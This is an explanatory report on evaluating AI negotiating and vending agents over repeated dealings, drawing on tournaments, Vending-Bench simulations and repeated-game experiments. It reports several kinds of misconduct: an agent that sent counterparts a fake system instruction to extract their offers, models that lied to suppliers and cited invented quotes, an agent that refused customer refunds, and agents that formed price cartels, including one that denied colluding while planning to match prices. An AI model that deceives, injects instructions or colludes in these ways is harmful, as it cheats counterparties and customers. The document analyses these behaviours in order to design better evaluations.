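The same reasoning applies to the buyer when the auction price falls below the agreed price. A wholesaler who could buy the same roses at auction for 12 cents a stem but pays the promised 20 gives up $4,000 on 50,000 stems. The future of the relationship must be worth at least that much to the wholesaler.

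These are lower bounds, and they depend on how strong a temptation the grower happened to face. In a season when the auction price stays near 20 cents, even a very valuable relationship gets a bound close to zero. A grower might also deliver out of habit or principle, or because other buyers would hear about a broken promise. The $5,000 would then overstate what this one wholesaler's business is worth.

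Macchiavello and Morjaria calculated such bounds from four years of customs records, which list the seller, buyer, quantity, price and date of every export sale. The estimated value of a relationship was higher when it was older and when it had more past trade. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for differences between relationships and for weaker ones ending sooner. They concluded that buyers gradually learn which growers are reliable.

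The ethnic violence that broke out in parts of Kenya after the disputed presidential election of December 2007 provided another test. Growers in the affected regions were missing half their workers on average and could replace only about 5% of them. To keep delivering, a grower might have to hire guards or set up camps for workers who feared attack. Many growers couldn't supply all their buyers, so they had to choose which ones to supply.

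During the crisis, growers delivered less reliably to their newest and oldest buyers than to those in between. A new relationship isn't yet worth much. A middle-aged one is worth more, and the buyer is still forming an opinion of the grower. A long-standing buyer has already seen years of reliable deliveries and won't conclude much from one missed shipment, so missing it does the grower little harm. The most valuable relationships therefore didn't get the most reliable deliveries, and an evaluator who ranked relationships by each side's behavior in the crisis would rank some of the strongest too low.

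A working-paper version of *The Value of Relationships* reports that a grower's reliability during the violence was positively correlated with the relationship's survival and later value. Good growers may have been better both at delivering during the violence and at maintaining relationships, but that matters little to a buyer who only wants to choose a supplier.

### Partners who cannot leave

A lasting relationship is weak evidence of good conduct if the partner had nowhere else to go. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria found in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* that global buyers were unable to shift their sourcing during the violence. A wholesaler who kept buying from a Kenyan grower in January 2008 may have done so out of loyalty or for lack of another supplier. The American Economic Association reports in a summary that Kenya's sales were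 back to their earlier volume by the next season, and takes this as evidence that buyers value growers they trust and don't want to search for untested ones. The difficulty of replacing a grower partly reflects trust in that grower and partly dependence on it, and total sales can't be used to separate the two.

Dependence can reverse a ranking. Suppose the hard bargainer and the milder agent from the packaging example each have 100 suppliers, and the following numbers renew after a year:

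| | Suppliers with no other large customer | Suppliers with alternatives | All suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer | 78 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86 of 100 |
| Milder agent | 20 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 76 of 100 |

The hard bargainer keeps more suppliers overall, although the milder agent keeps a larger share of each kind of supplier. Most of the hard bargainer's suppliers depend heavily on its business. It may have driven the others away in earlier years.

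To tell loyalty from dependence, an evaluator needs to know what other offers each supplier had when it renewed and how much of its business came from the agent. The clearest evidence of loyalty is staying despite a better offer. It also helps to know whether renewal required a decision. Macchiavello and Morjaria note that written contracts in the rose trade often renew automatically, so a renewal may mean only that nobody cancelled. Order sizes can reveal a partial departure that a yes-or-no measure would miss, such as a buyer who keeps the account open but moves 90% of its orders elsewhere.

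A supplier may leave a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as closing down or no longer making packaging. If it drops one customer and keeps similar ones, the customer's conduct is a more likely cause, especially if the departure follows soon after a dispute. The records should therefore include what the supplier did next, whether it left other customers at about the same time, and any earlier complaints or broken promises. A lower bid from a rival just before the departure suggests that price was the reason, though a supplier on good terms with the agent might have given it a chance to match the bid.

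With AI agents, an evaluator can test a relationship in simulation instead of waiting for a rival offer to appear in the market. The evaluator offers an agent's partner steadily better terms elsewhere and records the offer at which the partner leaves. If a supplier leaves one agent for 2% more and another only for 10% more, those figures measure the strength of each relationship far more precisely than a renewal does. Using copies of the same supplier for both agents would also keep the supplier's dependence on each agent equal.

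### Reputation registries for AI agents

At least one public reputation system for AI agents is already in use. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), began operating on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Customers can use it to look up an unfamiliar agent and read others' ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings, none of them withdrawn, from 197 addresses.

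In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records from three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 13, 2026, and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed any service.

eBay accepts ratings only from the two parties to a completed sale. ERC-8004 accepts them from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators, and an owner can get round this by opening another address. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, which had most of the ratings, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind Xiong and colleagues looked for. A typical rating there cost about a quarter of a cent to post.

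The ratings also have no common scale. Some reviewers enter a quality score out of 100, others enter an agent's revenue in dollars, and the registry's summary can average the two together. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one blockchain did not correlate significantly with scores on another. They should correlate at least a little if they measured some lasting quality of the agent.

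Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which address first sent money to each reviewer's address. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with no ratings. A shared source of money doesn't prove coordination, because an exchange can send money to thousands of unconnected customers. But the largest groups also rated many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like the work of a program than of separate customers.

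Xiong and colleagues did not test whether a low score makes an agent lose business, so the registry can't yet serve as a long-run criterion. No one can calculate an effective percent positive from it either, because it doesn't count the deals that nobody rated. Public payment records could in principle supply that count, but several agents may share one wallet, and then an observer can't tell which of them a customer was paying.

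## AI agents scored on single deals or on a year's profit

Public ratings show little so far about which AI agents anyone would deal with again, so most comparisons of agents come from tests. Some tests score a single deal, and others score an agent's profit over a simulated year of business. A year is long enough for quarrels and reputations to affect the profit, but this score counts only the agent's own money.

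### A tournament of single deals

The largest test of single deals is an online competition held in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 278 people write instructions for negotiating agents and then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions. Newer models might behave differently.

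The researchers used four immediate criteria: how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how many messages they needed, and how the counterpart rated the outcome, the process and the relationship (its subjective value).

Each pair of agents met six times in the final round, twice in each scenario with the roles swapped, but the agents had no record of earlier meetings. An agent began every negotiation with only a standard preface, its role, the details of the scenario and its designer's instructions. An agent that had been tricked over the chair would treat the same opponent as a stranger when they discussed the rent. It could respond only during the negotiation itself, by holding out or by ending it without a deal. About a third of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal.

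Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points in the two contract scenarios, and more dominant agents earned more. Warmer agents did better overall because they reached more deals.

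Which agent looks better therefore depends on what an impasse costs. In the contract negotiations, an agent that failed to reach a deal got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Here are two invented agents under that rule, and under another in which an impasse is worth 2,000 points because both have good offers elsewhere:

| | Warm agent | Dominant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 75% | 60% |
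| Points per deal | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Average if an impasse is worth 500 | 1,775 | 1,640 |
| Average if an impasse is worth 2,000 | 2,150 | 2,240 |

The dominant agent overtakes the warm one once an impasse is worth more than 1,400 points. Jared Curhan, a negotiation researcher who worked on the competition, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other treats it coldly. A large buyer could then treat a dependent supplier coldly without losing the deal, and a test of single deals would end before the supplier had found another customer.

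MIT Sloan (2026) describes one of the extreme agents, "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value, so scores on single deals were enough to show the problem.

A single deal was too short to show the long-run effects of the tactic used by "Inject+Voss". This agent sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its result in the competition only because the organisers had decided to count satisfaction. In business, a counterpart that remembered the trick would presumably not be fooled again, and might warn others.

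An agent can do well in a negotiation and still leave its counterpart satisfied. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations also had the second-highest counterpart satisfaction. Its instructions were to analyse its goals, the other side's likely priorities and its own walk-away point before bargaining.

In the preliminary round, agents haggled over the price of a used table. Competitors saw how their agents had done and then revised their instructions. The agents of the 157 people who entered both rounds became, on average, less warm and more dominant, even though warmer agents tended to get better results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change. Other explanations are possible, because there was no comparison group without feedback and the competitors also had a new practice scenario. Still, the change is some evidence that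 scoring people on single deals leads them to build agents that bargain harder.

The rankings of the top agents settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, so they are reliable. But they don't show how the agents would rank with partners that remembered them.

### What an AI counterpart's satisfaction is worth

Human negotiators' subjective value predicts whether they want to deal with someone again. If an AI counterpart's ratings did the same, an evaluator could use them to forecast the relationship at the end of every deal.

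Vaccaro and colleagues tested how well AI ratings match people's own, using transcripts from an earlier study in which people had negotiated and then filled in the Subjective Value Inventory. A separate AI agent read each transcript and answered the same questions in the person's role. Over 228 cases, its answers correlated .58 with the person's own, so they captured about a third of the variance. This shows that a model can estimate fairly well how a human felt at the end of a negotiation, but not that an AI agent that gives a low rating will later refuse to deal, demand more or retaliate. No one could have tested that with the competition's data, because the agents that gave the ratings made no further decisions.

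The link may not carry over to AI agents. Gratitude and positive language were associated with higher ratings in the competition. A language model that has just read a friendly conversation may give friendly answers to a questionnaire, then buy from whoever is cheapest. An evaluator could test this by leaving the transcript in the agent's memory and comparing its rating with the discount a stranger would later have to offer to win its business.

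### Selling colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods, including snowboards, a broken bicycle and 19 ping-pong balls, rather than the imaginary chairs the MIT agents traded. In December 2025, the company's Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained on their behalf on the office messaging system without further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

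Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two of the runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they also got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. The median price was $12.

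The people who got worse prices didn't notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 on average with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus, on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. People can thus be satisfied at the end of a deal despite getting a worse price, and a supplier who seems content at signing may be less so after comparing prices with a competitor.

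Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that gap came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Instructions mattered a good deal in the MIT results, but the MIT researchers told each agent to forget everything it knew about negotiation except its designer's advice, which would exaggerate the influence of that advice. With only 69 people, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect.

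One employee asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers and didn't want to seem like a haggler. Unlike the agents, he and his coworkers would keep seeing each other. Anthropic surveyed participants before they exchanged any goods or knew which market was real, which was too early to find out whether people thought less of a colleague whose agent had opened with an insulting offer.

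### Several rounds, one contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how strong demand was and a seller who didn't took turns proposing a quantity and a payment until one side accepted. Each round was another offer for the same contract, so a negotiation was a single deal however many rounds it took, and neither side could reward or punish the other after agreeing.

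The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, not counting losses from delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical solution, and lost 21 to 34% of the possible gain to the extra time, depending on how patient the parties were.

Even these immediate criteria rank the models differently. The strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible gain in an average of 3.25 rounds, while the weakest achieved 91.0% in 2.75. The strongest models score higher, by roughly 78 to 76, if each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, but the weakest score higher, by about 62 to 60, if the reduction is 20%. The order changes at a reduction of about 15%. These calculations assume that every negotiation takes the average number of rounds.

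An agent's share of the gain is an even less certain measure of its bargaining skill. The patience that the instructions assigned to each side accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that Liang and Xu's design could explain. Whether a model was buying or selling also mattered. When Alibaba's Qwen models dealt with one another, the buyer took 70% of the gain, which may reflect weak selling rather than skilled buying, since the seller was also a Qwen model. Against other companies' models, Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller and kept 27%.

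The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check to protect a firm from its own agent. A contract that loses the supplier money looks like a success for the buyer's agent at signing, but the supplier can't fill many orders at a loss. A buyer with a long-run interest in its supplier would therefore want to check the supplier's profit as well.

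### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the company Andon Labs, runs for much longer. An agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, bargains with suppliers and answers customers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial and things go wrong during the year. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the agent's score is its bank balance at the end. The leaderboard gives the average of five runs.

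Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 later averaged $11,181.87, which put it at the top of the leaderboard. These agents ran their businesses without competitors from other companies. In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

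Some of the profit came from lying. Claude World, an unsigned site, reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The model was also buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also cited made-up competing quotes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found similar behaviour in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that another distributor was "quoting lower".

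The 40% price cut resembles the hypothetical hard bargainer's 18% discount, except that the agent got it when it had nearly finished dealing with the supplier. A supplier that discovered the lie could have punished the agent on one order at most. So a year of business can consist of many short relationships, and a test that runs for thousands of messages may give each partner only two or three chances to respond. An evaluator should report how many times the agent dealt with each supplier as well as how long the simulation lasted.

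Customers fared no better with Claude Opus 4.7, which paid none of the hundreds of refunds they asked for.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models and made less money, and that the company found no deception by the model. This doesn't establish that dishonesty increases profit over a year, because the lower earnings may have another cause. Backlist relays a post that links Opus 4.8's lower score to its weakness against adversarial agents, and a model that is easily cheated would do badly however honest it was. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 also made more money than Opus 4.7 even though it refunded every customer and quoted suppliers only real prices.

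The agents' goal was to maximise their bank balance, so their conduct shows what they will do when only money counts. They might treat suppliers better if their instructions mentioned the following year.

### Broken agreements in the Arena

Rivals in the Arena are language models as well, and they can answer a broken promise with a price cut or a refusal to trade. In the round of July 24, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. (The trade magazine Vending Times gives Opus 5's $11,182 as its result in this competition, but that was its average from the solo test.)

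Vending Times reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Sol broke its first agreement early. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50 a day. By undercutting the others, Sol sells all 90 and makes $57.60. What happens next depends on how they respond:

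| Rivals' response the next day | Sol's daily profit afterwards | When Sol would have done better by keeping its word |
|---|---|---|
| Match Sol's price of $2.14 | $19.20 | After about four months |
| Cut the price to $1.50 | $0 | From the third day |

The mild response hardly punishes Sol, which loses only 30 cents a day. To tell whether betrayal increased Sol's profit, an evaluator therefore needs the daily prices and sales, not just the final balance. Sol may have come first because of its broken promises, despite them, or for unrelated reasons such as buying stock more cheaply.

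The number of broken agreements is also hard to interpret without the number of agreements made. Eleven breaches out of 200 would be a better record than two out of four. Some breaches may have been retaliation for another agent's breach. One round with three agents is too little data to show whether breaking agreements is related to profit, particularly when the agent with the fewest breaches came last and the one with the most came a close second.

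### Can the simulated partners punish?

Rivals in the Arena can clearly retaliate within the year. It is less clear whether the simulated suppliers and customers hold past treatment against an agent. The supplier that gave Opus 4.6 a 40% discount seems to have accepted the agent's claim of exclusive loyalty without checking it, although a real supplier might have asked others in the trade.

If suppliers and customers don't remember how they were treated, the simulation rewards bad conduct more than a real market would. An unpaid refund of $3 is then $3 of profit with no later loss, whenever in the year it happens. In an office building, the same agent would have to deal every morning with the people it had cheated. Running the simulated business for ten years wouldn't help, because suppliers and customers still wouldn't respond to past cheating.

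Anyone who controls the simulation can test this directly. They could save its state after a month, then run two copies from that point, one where the agent pays all refund requests and one where it pays none. If sales in the following months are the same, the customers don't punish the agent for refusing refunds. To test suppliers, they could reveal the agent's lie to the supplier in one copy, hide it in the other, and compare the supplier's next quotes. Each comparison needs several repetitions, since sales vary by chance.

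Stopping the score at the year's end is a problem even if everyone remembers, because the final bank balance doesn't reflect a supplier's goodwill or anger. An agent that knows when the year ends has the same reason to behave badly in December as a player in the last round of a repeated game. Suppose one agent finishes with $7,400 and another with $7,000, but the first has so annoyed its supplier that the next operator must pay 20 cents more a bottle. At 1,000 bottles a month, the higher price cancels the $400 lead in two months. To measure this effect, an evaluator could hand each business to an identical new agent for another three months and add that agent's profit to the score.

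### Lasting cooperation that harms outsiders

An agent could satisfy every long-run criterion considered so far and still do harm. In an Arena round described by Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. If such a cartel holds, the partners keep their promises, continue to deal with one another, and have no reason to retaliate. They would probably rate one another highly. But the customers, who had no part in the agreement, pay higher prices.

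If competition would have brought the three drink sellers' price down to $1.75, a floor of $2.15 costs customers an extra $36 a day at 90 bottles a day, or about $13,000 a year. The sellers' joint profit rises from $22.50 to $58.50 a day, a gain equal to the customers' loss if customers buy as much as before. They would really buy somewhat less, so the sellers would gain less, and some people would go without a drink they'd have bought at $1.75. When Sol broke its word to its two competitors, it saved customers a cent a bottle, and a price war would have saved them more.

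A measure that penalises broken promises and rewards lasting agreements would favour an agent that kept a cartel together over one that undermined it. When Andon Labs had Fable 5 compete with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, neither of the other two proposed fixing prices, but Fable 5 did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If the difference is real, a measure of how well agents cooperate with their partners could rank Fable 5 above Opus 4.8 for conduct that is illegal in most markets.

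Evaluators can miss price fixing if they look only for explicit agreements. In a case summarised in NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching a competitor's price can be ordinary competition, so an evaluator can't identify collusion from the messages or the prices alone. A better check is to run the same market with agents that can't communicate and see how much lower prices settle. But agents can learn to keep prices high without communicating, so the evaluator also needs to compare prices with costs.

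Of the long-run criteria, continuation and retaliation cover only the parties to a relationship, and reputation covers outsiders only if someone asks them. An evaluator of purchasing agents could also measure the prices final customers pay and the share of business that goes to suppliers outside the group. Some lasting agreements would still score well on those measures. For example, a buyer and a supplier who plan deliveries together can lower costs for both and charge customers less, and a manufacturer wants its agent to keep up that kind of cooperation.

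## AI agents that face the same partner for many rounds

In the vending simulations, an agent often dealt with a supplier only a few times, so the supplier had little chance to respond to bad treatment. In a repeated game, the partner can respond in every round. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play one another for hundreds of rounds and varied how much of the past the copies could see. In most settings, agents that saw more of the past cooperated less.

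They used seven models and four games:

| Game | Players | Cooperating means | Points each if all cooperate | Points each if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Cooperating | 200 | 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | Making the highest claim | 5 | 2 |
| Public goods game | 3 | Paying a point into a shared pool | 1.5 | 1 |
| Trust game | 2 | Cooperating | 10 | 4 |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less also gains 2 points and the other loses 2. In the public goods game, the pool of contributions grows by half and the players share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

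Before each move, an agent read the rules and the results of the most recent rounds, up to a set limit between 0 and 80 rounds. The agent was told that it would keep meeting the same partner, that there was a 99% chance of another round, and that it should maximise its total long-run payoff. It then reasoned in writing and chose its move.

### More history, less cooperation

GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study, cooperated in 92.1% of its moves in the prisoner's dilemma when shown two past rounds and in 20.6% when shown 80. Most of the drop came between three rounds (84.9%) and five (36.2%), so even a fairly short record can greatly reduce cooperation.

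Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as declining. Between history lengths of 2 and 80, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of them. The other three are all Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 points. The trust game shows how differently the models reacted:

| Model | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
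|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% |

Mistral-7B rises from sixth place to second because the scores of the models above it drop sharply. The rank correlation between the two columns is .54, compared with .57 for the public goods game and .60 for the traveler's dilemma. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but an evaluator who tests agents with a short memory to save money could clearly rank them differently from one who uses a long memory.

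A model's rate of cooperation can also fall much further than its payoff. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made the highest claim 88.9% of the time with two rounds visible and 8.0% with 80. Its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, presumably because both copies mostly claimed 4 instead of 5. The lower payoff still included about two thirds of what full cooperation adds over mutual defection.

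Anyone can download the weights of all seven models, and none was among the strongest available when the study appeared. Within the group, larger size did little to prevent large drops, since GPT-OSS-120B held steady in the prisoner's dilemma but fell by more than 70 points in each of the other three games.

### How many rounds did they play?

The paper describes the games in one place as continuing with probability .99 after each round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds, and elsewhere as always lasting 500 rounds. These designs are very different, because games with a 1% chance of stopping after each round last about 100 rounds on average, and only about one in 150 reaches round 500.

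The agents almost certainly played all 500 rounds of each game, although they were told before every move that the game might be about to end. Liu and colleagues report 378,000 reasoning traces, which is exactly 500 for each of the 756 games (seven models, four different games, nine history lengths and three runs). If the games had ended at random, they would have had about 75,000 rounds altogether.

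The length of the game affects how much the early rounds count in the averages. The first hundred rounds make up a fifth of a 500-round game, but would make up about 64% of all rounds played if games ended at random. Liu and colleagues also report a discounted payoff, in which each round counts for 99% as much as the one before. With 80 rounds visible, the discounted payoff is higher than the plain average in 15 of the 18 declining settings, so agents mostly earned more early in the game than later.

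The two payoffs together give a rough idea of how much more. Let a be the average payoff in the first 100 rounds and b the average in the last 400, and suppose payoffs are steady within each period. Then

plain average = .20a + .80b

discounted payoff = .64a + .36b

GPT-OSS-120B had a plain average of 4.75 in the trust game and a discounted payoff of 6.00, which gives about 7.0 points a round early and 4.2 later. The same calculation for all seven models, with 80 rounds visible, gives:

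| Model | First 100 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The same three models lead in both periods. The other four differ by about two points a round at first but by less than a fifth of a point later, when they all score close to 4, the score for mutual defection, so an early lead among those four predicts almost nothing about their later scores.

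These estimates compare models, and each figure averages three runs. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the first rounds of a run predicted its last ones. Runs of the same model could end at very different levels of cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B, playing the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, cooperated 34.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. With three runs, that means roughly one run of almost full cooperation and two of almost none.

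Most earlier studies of language models in repeated games lasted no more than ten rounds, which is too short to test the effect of a long memory. In round ten, an agent has only nine past rounds to read, so agents with history lengths of 10 and 80 would have read the same record throughout and differed only in the stated length of their memory.

### The length of the record or its contents

A longer record makes a longer prompt, and language models sometimes handle long prompts badly. To separate this from the effect of what the record contained, Liu and colleagues repeated the trust game with 80 rounds always visible, but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. Only the latest few rounds were real. The table gives cooperation rates by which rounds the agents saw. Its first column of figures comes from the main experiment, where they saw two real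 rounds and nothing else:

| Model | 2 real | 2 real, 78 invented | 20 real, 60 invented | 40 real, 40 invented | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 97.4% | 53.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 87.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 84.0% | 24.8% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 13.5% | 3.4% |

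All five models cooperated more when they saw 78 invented rounds of cooperation than when they saw only two real rounds. A long record can therefore help if it shows cooperation. In real play, however, the agents' own moves make up the record. A tit-for-tat player responds only to the last round, but an agent that reads 80 rounds still sees an old defection long after its partner has stopped defecting, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

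Evaluators can also use invented records to test agents with little effort. To learn how an agent behaves after a long quarrel, an evaluator could write 80 rounds of quarrel, show them to the agent and observe its next few moves. The test wouldn't show whether the agent would have got into such a quarrel.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues paired agents that were given histories of different lengths. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated in 32.3% of its moves when it was given two past rounds, while the copy it played against was given 80 and cooperated in 4.2%. The four other models they tested also cooperated less with the longer history. Part of the gap may come from the players' roles, because the second player always had the longer history in the published results. The second player always gains by defecting, while the first gains only if the second defects too.

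The public goods game is a fairer comparison because all players have the same payoffs. In that game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short record cooperated 37.7% of the time, while the two long-record copies in its group cooperated 5.0% of the time. For Llama-4-Scout-17B, the rates were 90.7% and 89.8%, so record length made hardly any difference.

Written reasoning may reduce cooperation by giving an agent room to list its partner's past defections. When Liu and colleagues told agents to answer without reasoning, with 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher than with reasoning in 17 of the 28 settings, lower in four and the same in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100% in the trust game. But turning reasoning off does not always help, as Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 53.0% to zero in the public goods game.

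### Forgiving or merely compliant?

Liu and colleagues noticed that the models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future and less about past patterns and risks. To test whether this kind of reasoning sustains cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of it. They took the examples from six models playing the public goods game, using another language model to select reasoning that paid attention to long-term consequences.

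With 80 rounds visible, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games not used in training, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

About 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the improvement in untrained games makes it less likely that the model had only memorised an action. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence for their argument, because the label used for the cooperative move in the other games stands for the lowest claim in that game. The model could still have learned a general habit of picking whatever benefits everyone. Training a second copy on equally cooperative examples with no reasoning about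 the future would have helped to show whether the model had learned this habit or had learned to consider the future.

The trained model also played only against copies of itself. Two agents that always cooperate would score 100% in that test. So would two agents that punish defection and then forgive it, but only the second kind could protect itself against a partner that defects.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, propose measures that distinguish the two. One is the conditional cooperation drop, which is how often an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation minus how often it cooperates after its partner alone defected. Here are two invented agents that play twelve rounds against the same scripted partner (C for cooperate and D for defect):

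| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Agent A | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Agent B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each agent scores 34 points and cooperates in ten of twelve rounds. Agent A always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after a betrayal, so its drop is 1. Agent B cooperates after seven of eight rounds of mutual cooperation and after both betrayals, so its drop is −.13. A punishes each betrayal once and then cooperates again, while B tolerates both betrayals and then cheats a cooperative partner at the end.

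An evaluator with a log of moves can record these differences separately:

| Signal | What to count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Betrayals answered with a defection in the next round | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Forgiveness | Returns to cooperation right after retaliating | 2 of 2 | None possible |
| Endgame defection | Unprovoked defections in the last two rounds | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

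Forgiveness is undefined for an agent that never retaliates, and scoring such an agent as perfectly forgiving would reward compliance. If the partner never defects, the evaluator would again have to insert a few defections to measure forgiveness. Endgame defection is a meaningful measure only if the agent knows when the game will end.

Jung and colleagues had small models play 30-round games against extortionate and generous strategies like those described earlier. The models they name as examples have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Ordinary instruction-following models tended to be reluctant to retaliate, which made them easy to exploit, a pattern the researchers call passive compliance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, undermined cooperation by putting too much weight on immediate payoffs.

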